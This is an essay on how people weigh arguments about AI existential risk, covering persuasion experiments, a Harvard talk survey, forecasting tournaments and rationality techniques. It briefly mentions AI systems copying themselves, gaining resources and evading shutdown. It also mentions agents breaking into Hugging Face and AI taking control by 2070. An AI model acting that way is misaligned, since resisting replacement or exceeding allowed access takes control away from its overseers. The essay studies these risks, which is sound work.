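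Hinton's account is easier to check. When he left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. One reason was that many copies of a digital system can learn different things and share all of it, which brains can't do. In a 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Hinton said that human-level AI would not arrive before 2070, so he remembered his earlier estimate correctly.

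The profile also shows that he was already worried about AI before 2023, which the story of a sudden change of mind that year leaves out. He told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, and that he continued his work because the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He was worried about misuse, not about AI systems seeking power for themselves, but he had evidently thought about harm and continued for a reason unrelated to its likelihood.

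Two famous converts are also a poor sample, because newspapers report when an AI pioneer turns against his field but seldom when a scientist reads the same arguments and remains unconvinced.

### Sceptics who knew the arguments

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Jeff Kaufman that machines as clever as people would probably exist eventually but were very far off (*Conversation with Michael Littman*, 2017). He saw no value in work on long-term risk. Gates interviewed him in 2022 and published the transcript under his name with his permission. In September 2025, he said on a podcast produced by Amii (2025), a Canadian AI institute, that people were in charge: "Programs are not in charge, they're programs."

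By itself, this last remark sounds much like the claim that AIs won't harm us because they are our offspring. It describes who is in charge now, while the argument is about systems that might take over later. But by then Littman had discussed that argument in at least two long conversations, and in 2017 he had named a step he doubted, that the danger was close enough to work on. If his doubt was about timing, the progress in AI between 2017 and 2025 should have weakened it. Only Littman can say whether it did, or whether he had other reasons that kept him just as calm.

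Others recorded his opinions at the time, so the record doesn't depend on his memory. This matters for people who stay sceptical as well as for converts, because people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

Gates also interviewed David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, in *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022). Duvenaud, by contrast, later spent an extended sabbatical on Anthropic's Alignment Science team and co-wrote the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, according to the research organisation Forethought. Gates asked both men similar questions, so hearing the arguments in a long interview clearly doesn't lead everyone to the same conclusion. Gates can't take credit for Duvenaud's later work, because Duvenaud may already have been heading that way.

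Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he no longer found the central argument of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* very compelling. The argument was popular among his colleagues, and he still considered AI safety a high priority. He questioned the book's assumption that AI would jump suddenly from modest abilities to overwhelming ones, leaving no time to notice and correct faults. He also doubted that engineers could make a system highly capable while making little progress on giving it the right goals.

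Garfinkel had little to gain professionally from weakening the case for his own field, so self-interest probably doesn't explain his doubts. It could more plausibly explain why he still ranked the field highly. He also published his objections in slides and a draft, so readers can assess them without relying on his memory of how he reached them.

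## Experiments that present the arguments

Someone can hear an argument about AI risk and raise their estimate of the risk without evaluating the argument. People can also be persuaded of false conclusions. According to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards was as effective at strengthening people's belief in conspiracy theories as at weakening it. An experiment on AI risk therefore has to separate the effect of a good argument from the effect of hearing any argument at all.

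### Strong and weak arguments

Psychologists who study persuasion test whether people weigh the content of an argument by giving some people strong arguments and others weak ones for the same conclusion, then checking whether the strong ones move people much further. If both move people about equally, people are responding to something else, such as the tone, the source or a feeling that the experimenter expects them to change their answer. Suppose a strong case for AI risk raised the average estimate of that risk by 10 percentage points and a weak one raised it by 8. The quality of the argument would then account for only 2 of the 10 points.

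Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, gave undergraduates a message that went against their own opinions. JoVE, a journal that publishes filmed experiments, describes a version in which students hear a recording in favour of a compulsory final exam in their main subject. The experimenters vary the strength of the arguments, the expertise of the source and whether the change would affect the listeners personally, which makes eight groups. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, used magazine advertisements endorsed by sports celebrities or by average citizens. Students who had a stake in the product were influenced more by the quality of the arguments, and less by the endorser, than students who had little.

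If this carries over to AI, people who think the risk has nothing to do with them will mostly judge the arguments by who is making them. The scientist who changed the subject to lunch may have been able to weigh the argument but seen no reason to.

In this design, experimenters often choose their "strong" arguments by checking in advance which ones give people favourable thoughts, so a strong argument may just be a pleasant one. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* describes an experiment suggesting that earlier studies had confused how well an argument supports its claim with how attractive the claim is. In experiments on AI risk, an argument could instead seem stronger because it describes a more horrifying outcome. The strong and weak arguments should therefore describe the same catastrophe and differ only in the support they give for expecting it.

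Equal responses to strong and weak arguments also don't prove that people are careless. Someone who knows they can't judge arguments about AI, and who follows Alexander's advice to ignore convincing ones, would barely change their mind in either case.

### Arguments shown to the public

The closest thing to this design for AI risk is an informal poll described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It covered about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and then estimated the likelihood again. Ten of the arguments were real, and AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets them out. One, much like Carlsmith's, is that people will build highly competent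 AI agents without managing to give them goals compatible with human welfare. The eleventh was a dummy that the researchers introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, although its only conclusion was that AI might contribute a great deal to making music.

In the main round, 20 per cent of participants raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent did not change them. The real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. The music argument ranked third from last at raising estimates. Participants found it the third most compelling, though people who weigh content should not find it compelling at all.

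However, with 500 people divided among eleven arguments, each argument had only about 45 readers. If every argument had the same 20 per cent chance of raising a reader's estimate, one might easily raise the estimates of seven readers and another those of eleven, so the ranking is partly luck. There is some evidence that it is not only luck, because the arguments that the poll's organisers considered worst did roughly worst at raising estimates. Some of the changes were probably accidental too. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice.

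The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often use it. A commenter noticed that it gave 5 per cent as an example of the probability that experts put on human extinction. Participants' own first estimates averaged 24 per cent, with a median of 11. The argument may have failed to alarm people because those who trusted the experts and had started above 5 per cent had good reason to lower their estimates.

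In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. In later rounds, without counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Perhaps the participants weighed both sides and found the objections better, or perhaps they went along with whatever they had read last. A round with deliberately silly objections would help to decide between these explanations. If silly objections lowered estimates as much as serious ones, the second would be more likely.

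*Headlines* give readers even less to weigh. Some critics say that talk of existential risk distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five headlines about existential risks, each with a short lead text. A second group saw headlines about immediate risks, a third saw headlines about benefits, and a control group saw none.

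The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, but this was not significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses tested. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which was just short of significance after correction, but there was no such drop in the third. People also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, so the evidence that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms is weak.

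Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so differences in style can't easily explain why the groups answered differently. But a headline mostly states a conclusion, so readers could have moved by a quarter of a point because they trust newspapers or because they had thought about the risk.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half the versions described the systems in human terms (nobody understands "how they think") and half avoided such terms. The wording made little or no difference to nearly all the opinions they measured. This is weak evidence against the worry that people respond to tone alone, because the articles didn't argue for anything and so gave the tone little to strengthen.

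Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The result for loss of human control, the topic closest to existential risk, was inconclusive. The researchers asked different questions about testing and control before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the apparent loss of confidence in testing could partly reflect the change of question. They repeated the question about society word for word, which makes that result more reliable. However, that question was the vaguest of the three, and a gloomier mood could change a reader's answer even if they didn't accept any particular step of the argument.

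Larger shifts appear when people estimate the probability of extinction directly. *Paper summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes ten surveys of 50 people each. After people saw a media item about the risk, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Depending on the type of item, between 26 and 64 per cent of participants became more aware of the risk by the researchers' measure, and videos had more effect than articles. This comparison can't show that people favoured better arguments, because videos and articles differ in many other ways.

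*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants repeatedly saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first overall and existential risk last, though existential risk ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Because the ranking is relative, one theme has to come last even if every message is persuasive. The result may help campaigners choose a slogan, but it doesn't measure whether people accept the argument about extinction. Someone who fully accepts it could still be more willing to sign a petition about jobs.

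### Readings for machine-learning researchers

Specialists might weigh content better than the public, since they can check more of it. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns asked 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. Essays by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first, and a talk by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI came last.

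The low ranking of Carlsmith's unusually careful case does not necessarily show that careful argument counts for little, because the researchers gave several kinds of reason for disliking materials. Some wanted empirical evidence and less speculation, which concerns content. Some disliked philosophical approaches, which could concern either content or style. Others wanted to hear from AI researchers, which concerns the source. An experiment could separate the effect of the source from the effects of content and style by showing everyone the same passage, attributed to a philosopher for half of them and to a machine-learning researcher for the rest.

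The eight pieces didn't argue for the same conclusion either. One commenter pointed out that Steinhardt makes no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentions alignment, and guessed that a typical researcher would read him and carry on as before. The ranking may partly reflect a preference for texts that make weaker claims. A talk by Gates came second, possibly in part because participants were being polite, if they knew who was running the study. Gates and Burns called the study a small pilot and did not measure whether anyone's view of the risk had changed.

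### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the risk. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin had collected objections beforehand. One, similar to Thorstad's suggestion, was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

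*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of a survey that the audience answered both before and after the event. About 180 people came, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and the analysis covers the 89 whose two sets of answers the researchers could match. The main question asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent, and the researchers calculated averages from the midpoints.

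The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The researchers also report that the median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but 20 points was the smallest possible rise because the two middle ranges are each 20 points wide. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The table groups them by how much they said they had already heard or read about the arguments.

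| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone (including one person who had heard nothing) | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The difference between newcomers and experts is hard to attribute to chance. If familiarity had no effect on which nine of these 25 people moved up, all nine would be newcomers only about once in 400 times. The downward movement among experts could more easily be chance, since only two of them moved down.

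Newcomers may have moved because the arguments were new to them, while the experts had taken them into account years before. That would be a good sign. But newcomers were also the least able to spot a weak step and had the most reason to trust a confident speaker, so deference could produce the same pattern. The talk may also have affected how familiar people said they were with the arguments, because Kestin and Soares asked about this only after the event. Someone the talk had surprised might say they had known only "a little", and someone it had left unmoved might feel they had already known the arguments. Asking in the first survey would have avoided this problem.

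Kestin and Soares report that people's average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and that those whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence. They take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but it is just as compatible with uncritical persuasion, because people generally feel surer after a speaker has won them over. The largest gain in confidence, 0.8 points, was among people who had known only a little about the subject an hour earlier. Some of them may have seen how the argument fits together, while others may have become more confident than an hour's acquaintance justifies.

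The study had no control group, and the speaker whose talk it tested helped write it up. Random changes of mind would have gone in both directions about equally, so they don't explain why 29 people moved up and only 6 moved down. But people may have felt they ought to report more worry after hearing a warning, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to skip the second, the results overstate the talk's effect.

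The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was about ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023, and 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After he spoke, 96 per cent agreed.

### Dialogues with a language model

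A conversation, unlike a talk, can address the listener's own objection. Language models let researchers hold thousands of such conversations under controlled conditions. Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of dialogues about AI risk, but trials on other subjects suggest how one might turn out.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a model that tried to persuade them. Conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than a single written message from it did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 changed them 52 per cent more than its written message did. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. If the effect of a talk about AI risk fades at the same rate, the average rise of about 6 points at Harvard would have shrunk to between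 2 and 3 points by mid-April.

In such dialogues, it doesn't seem to matter much who people think they are talking to. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a model argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI tool and others that they were talking to a human expert, and also varied how human the tone was. Participants in every group lost similar amounts of confidence in their beliefs, which suggests that the facts and evidence in the conversation caused the change.

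But people who respond to evidence can still be misled if they can't tell whether it is true. In the experiments where GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories, it became far less persuasive when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. Participants had apparently been taking account of what the model told them, much of which was false. Similarly, someone who hears an argument about AI risk may reason well from the speaker's description of a laboratory test and still reach the wrong conclusion because the description is wrong.

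*Just the Facts* (2026) describes a design that researchers could adapt to AI risk. In one version of the dialogue, the model has to persuade people without evidence or rational argument. In another, it gives information without trying to persuade. A control group discusses an irrelevant topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs, which shows how much answers change just from asking people the same question twice.

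None of the experiments on AI risk shows that people weigh the arguments well. The music argument and Field's small test, in which researchers reacted similarly to quite different passages, give some reason to suspect that they often don't, but both had too few readers per text to rule out a real difference. A better experiment would use four dialogues, presenting a strong and a weak case on each side. The weak case for the risk might be that many films show machines taking over, and the weak case against it might be the remark about our offspring. Participants who weigh content should change their views more after the strong case than after the weak one, whichever side it supports. Participants are too easily frightened if even a weak case for the risk moves them but only a strong case against it does, and too easily reassured if the reverse is true.

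## Forecasting tournaments with long discussion

None of the experiments above gave people much more than an hour with the arguments. If people disagree about AI risk mainly because they haven't thought about it, paying them to think and argue for weeks should bring their views closer together. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises an extreme version of this, a theorem by Robert Aumann. Rational people who start from identical prior probabilities must give the same estimate once each person's estimate and rationality are common knowledge among them. People who still disagree after comparing estimates may therefore have started from different assumptions, or some of them may be reasoning badly, or they may doubt that the others reason well. Two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute help to narrow down which of these explanations apply to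 AI risk.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts. It also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and could predict other participants' forecasts.

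The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the superforecasters. The groups were furthest apart on AI, where the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few people, even the most active participants, changed their minds during the tournament.

However, many participants didn't get four months of good discussion. According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of the superforecasters. One participant recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, in which replies often took more than a week and he had forgotten what he had written by the time they came. Another had wanted to set up calls, because he doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects.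 Participants also had to divide their time among 172 questions, and one person spent 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics.

Scott Alexander, discussing the results in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that even a smart person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant on the worried side, admitted that he wasn't ready to explain his disagreement to people who thought recent AI progress was hype, because he had mostly forgotten that smart people held that view.

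### Eight weeks on one question

The institute then tried again with fewer people and one main question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the risk of extinction by AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the first of the concerned participants.

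The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics had extra reading and could question AI risk experts in three one-hour sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views before looking for the source of their disagreement.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
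|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 points to 19.9, but little of this seems to have come from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the public and political response to AI risk, since GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to pay attention. One of these three halved an estimate of 60 per cent. Only one of the six cited what sounds like an argument about the risk itself, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. The sceptics moved in both directions, and their median rose slightly while their mean fell.

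Participants in such projects don't often change their minds anyway. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars in other fields on whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34 per cent reported a shift, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer.

The definition of catastrophe accounts for some of the gap. It required extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive (or almost no economy) for a million years. An AI system that took power permanently but let most people live would not count, although it would satisfy the last step of Carlsmith's argument. Many sceptics stressed how hard it is to kill everyone. But the gap remained large when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, with medians of 32 per cent and 1 per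 cent.

The sceptics took the danger seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of such mass death as they would to a 25 per cent chance.

The two sides also seem to have mostly understood each other's arguments. At the end, everyone listed the best arguments on both sides, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. Concerned participants knew that sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments without real examples, and sceptics could explain instrumental convergence. But the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out that group's first point, that humanity survives only if many things go right. This omission matters because the sceptics' own first point was the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues also compared the lists themselves, and a blind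 judge would have made the comparison more convincing.

### What would change their minds

In this project, a *crux* was a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. Most would be answerable by 2030. CFAR teaches a related conversation technique called double crux. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising. They estimated how likely each event was and how large the risk would be if it happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate the risk if it didn't happen. The table gives the group medians for five of the questions.

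| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.78% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.67% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
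| Three of five named alignment researchers have halved their estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.39% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.89% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The question about evaluators, which named the organisation now called METR, was the best one the researchers found for bringing the sides together. To see how much it could help, start with each side's present estimate, which should be the average of its two conditional estimates, weighted by the chance of the event:

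- Concerned: 0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 22.78 = 23.3 per cent
- Sceptics: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.11 per cent

The gap is therefore 23.2 points. If evaluators find these abilities, it becomes 25 − 1 = 24 points, and if they don't, it becomes 22.78 − 0.10 = 22.7 points. The expected gap depends on whose probability for the event one uses:

- Concerned group's 25 per cent: 0.25 × 24 + 0.75 × 22.68 = 23.0 points
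- Sceptics' 1 per cent: 0.01 × 24 + 0.99 × 22.68 = 22.7 points

So the answer should narrow the gap by 0.2 to 0.5 points, or about 1 to 2 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues report a larger effect for the median pair of opponents, whose gap should fall by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 points to 21.48. The group medians give a different result because they combine answers from different people. By either measure, nearly all of the disagreement would remain in 2030.

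A frightening result would widen the gap in percentage points, because the concerned group's estimate would rise by more than the sceptics'. But the ratio between the estimates would shrink, with the concerned group's going from more than 200 times the sceptics' to 25 times.

Such small effects are partly a matter of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of ever raising it to 1 per cent, because a one in ten chance of 1 per cent already accounts for the whole 0.1. But a large disagreement can still depend on a single near-term question. In an invented example from the same report, Alice puts the risk at 1 per cent and Bob puts it at 40. Both think extinction is about 90 per cent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 per cent likely if it doesn't. They differ only over the chance of that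 growth, which Alice puts at 1 per cent and Bob at 44. In 2030 they will almost agree, whether or not that growth happens, but the real participants found no question that would bring them so close together.

For each group, the most informative question resolving before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic's forecast would not change if leading alignment researchers became much less worried, but would change if superforecasters became more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important new evidence, though it could also be deference.

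### Whose forecasts have been better

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
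| Best AI score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on all four outcomes, whereas in the contests mentioned earlier, experts underestimated AI by more than other forecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would have given the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters' did. But fast progress in language models probably drove all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. On any single outcome, the experts gave the actual result only two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

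Experts overestimated progress in climate technology by more than superforecasters did. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical participant in either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

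The correlations between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their concern about extinction were all close to zero. This makes it hard to settle the dispute by track record, though 38 questions, only some of them about AI, may be too few to reveal a modest relationship.

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent test results that the median member of the institute's expert panel was still substantially underestimating AI progress. Expectations have since risen, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters both expected more from AI in spring 2026 than they had nine months earlier.

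These errors weaken the objection that dangerous AI is too far off to matter. They do less to weaken the position of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 88 per cent. On a question about how well AI would write code by 2030, the sceptics expected slightly better performance than the concerned group did, and their estimate of the risk was 0.12 per cent whichever way that question resolved. Someone who already expects very capable AI and still sees little danger before 2100 has no obvious reason to worry more if it arrives early, unless the safeguards they were counting on need time.

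### Deep assumptions or poor reasoning

Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about the world in general. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The groups gave similar chances (40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics) that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. So they disagreed more about how soon and how completely AI could go terribly wrong than about whether it could. In the tournament, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for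 pandemics and nuclear weapons, which again suggests that something broader than their view of AI affected the answers.

However, calling this a difference of world view may explain too little. The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that nobody had checked whether they trust such arguments on other subjects. If they don't, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another commenter replied that people who predict a break with history have to give a theory of why it will happen, while their opponents can just point to the past. If so, the group's trust in theory results from its position and doesn't explain it.

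Participants also seem to have reasoned less carefully than one would expect from the long hours. They spent about ten minutes on each of 33 crux questions and about an hour each on only four. Two of the four were more careful versions of questions they had already answered quickly, and the answers changed a good deal. One concerned "warning shots", two AI disasters with a growing number of deaths. In the quick version, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 37 per cent if the disasters happened and 23 per cent if they didn't. In the longer version, it was 17 per cent if they happened and still 23 per cent if they didn't, so the disasters now lowered the estimated risk. Perhaps the extra time led people to consider how governments would react, or perhaps the new wording mattered. Either way, the quick answers are poor evidence of what would change anyone's mind,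 and most of the search for cruxes relied on them.

The selection of participants also made agreement unlikely. The organisers chose people who strongly disagreed, and some participants in the earlier tournament thought that having opposing teams had made people stubborn. One superforecaster argued in the comments that a complicated argument is probably weak if careful people with little reason to be biased spend many hours on it and remain unconvinced. A participant answered that failing to convince people chosen for their scepticism is much weaker evidence than failing to convince randomly chosen superforecasters. That objection doesn't apply to the first tournament, which hadn't selected its superforecasters for scepticism, and few of them changed their views either. But the first tournament had less thorough discussion, so neither project has tested typical superforecasters under good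 conditions.

Deep assumptions seem to explain better why the gap stayed so large. Ten-minute answers and stubborn teams can't easily explain why people who understand each other's case and expect equally capable machines still differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Lack of thought is an even poorer explanation for these 22 people. The sceptics had spent some 80 hours on a subject that Salamon's scientist dropped before lunch, and they could say which steps they doubted and what evidence would change their minds. Their example shows that more thought need not lead to more worry, but it can't show what the scientist would have concluded.

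## What rationality training teaches

Few people will ever spend 80 hours on AI risk, as the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration did. CFAR wanted to help people get past their first intuition about it. According to AnnaSalamon, people practised forming their own beliefs about everyday matters. They could then try the same techniques on AI, where they would otherwise copy their neighbours or defer to people with credentials.

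People get quick feedback on everyday predictions. Someone who predicts how many guests will come to her party on Saturday finds out that day and can adjust if she was wrong, but she may wait decades to learn whether she was right about AI escaping human control by 2070. CFAR's idea therefore depends on *transfer*, which means applying a trained skill to problems the training did not cover.

*Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021) gives the steps for most of the techniques and a rating of CFAR's confidence in each. In the introduction, CFAR warns that reading about the techniques, like reading about how to swing a tennis racket, probably does little to improve one's skill. It also says it doesn't know how using the handbook without attending a workshop affects people.

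| Technique | What a person does | CFAR's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inner simulator | Pictures a situation and notices what they expect to happen | Firm |
| Double crux | Looks, with an opponent, for a claim that could change both their minds | Preliminary |
| Goal factoring | Lists what an action achieves and looks for a better way to get it | Anecdotally strong |
| Hamming questions | Sets time aside for the most important problem they face | Anecdotally strong |

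"Firm" means research supports the ideas behind a class. "Anecdotally strong" means CFAR refined the class using participants' feedback but has little or no formal research on it, and "preliminary" means the ideas are untested. Double crux, the technique closest to an argument about AI, has the weakest support. Sabien writes that the class on Hamming questions is based on a single anecdote and would not benefit from formal testing, which is odd for a course on checking beliefs against experience.

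CFAR gives its highest rating to *trigger-action planning*, in which a person links a specific cue to a small action and mentally rehearses the link ten times. Sabien cites a review of 94 studies in which such plans helped people reach their goals. The technique builds habits and can't show whether a belief is true, but it could remind someone to use the other techniques. The cue might be noticing that they have just dismissed a large question in one sentence, and the action might be to ask, "What do I actually expect to see?"

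### Turning the offspring remark into a prediction

Suppose a biologist named Ruth hears about AI risk over lunch and says, "AIs wouldn't do that, because they're our offspring." Her colleague Samir, who is worried about AI, asks if they can examine the remark together.

They start with the *inner simulator*, CFAR's name for what a person expects to see happen, as opposed to what they say they believe. Sabien gives three ways to prompt it. People can picture a scene and watch what happens next, ask how shocked they would be by a particular outcome, or assume a plan has failed and explain why. He stresses that vague questions produce useless answers, so Samir first asks Ruth which AI she has in mind and what it wouldn't do.

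Ruth imagines an AI system that books appointments for a hospital and has read an email saying that technicians will replace it tonight. She expects it to keep booking appointments and would be very surprised if it copied itself to a computer outside the hospital.

Samir then changes one detail, so that the system is still built by people but has learned only from share prices, never from human writing. Ruth finds that she would be much less surprised if this system copied itself. Both systems are equally our offspring, so her confidence must have come from something else, apparently the human writing. She replaces her remark with the claim that systems trained on human writing pick up human scruples and keep to them even when this stops them from finishing a task.

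Researchers can test that claim by giving language models tasks that are easier to finish by breaking a rule or harming a bystander, and counting how often the models do so. Ruth may already have to narrow the claim, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face had presumably learned from human writing too. She could say that the scruples cover killing people but not breaking into computers, or give up the claim.

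Samir also asks Ruth to imagine that it is 2070, AI systems have taken control, and she has to explain how it happened. CFAR calls this *pre-hindsight*. Sabien cites a 1989 study in which people who imagined that an outcome had already occurred thought of more plausible ways it could happen. This is useful for finding weak points in a plan, but he also cites research suggesting that people judge a scenario more likely when they can imagine it easily. The exercise could therefore raise Ruth's estimate without giving her any evidence. To balance it, she should also imagine a 2070 in which AI never threatened anyone and explain why. Perhaps customers stopped paying for models that broke rules, and companies learned to train better ones.

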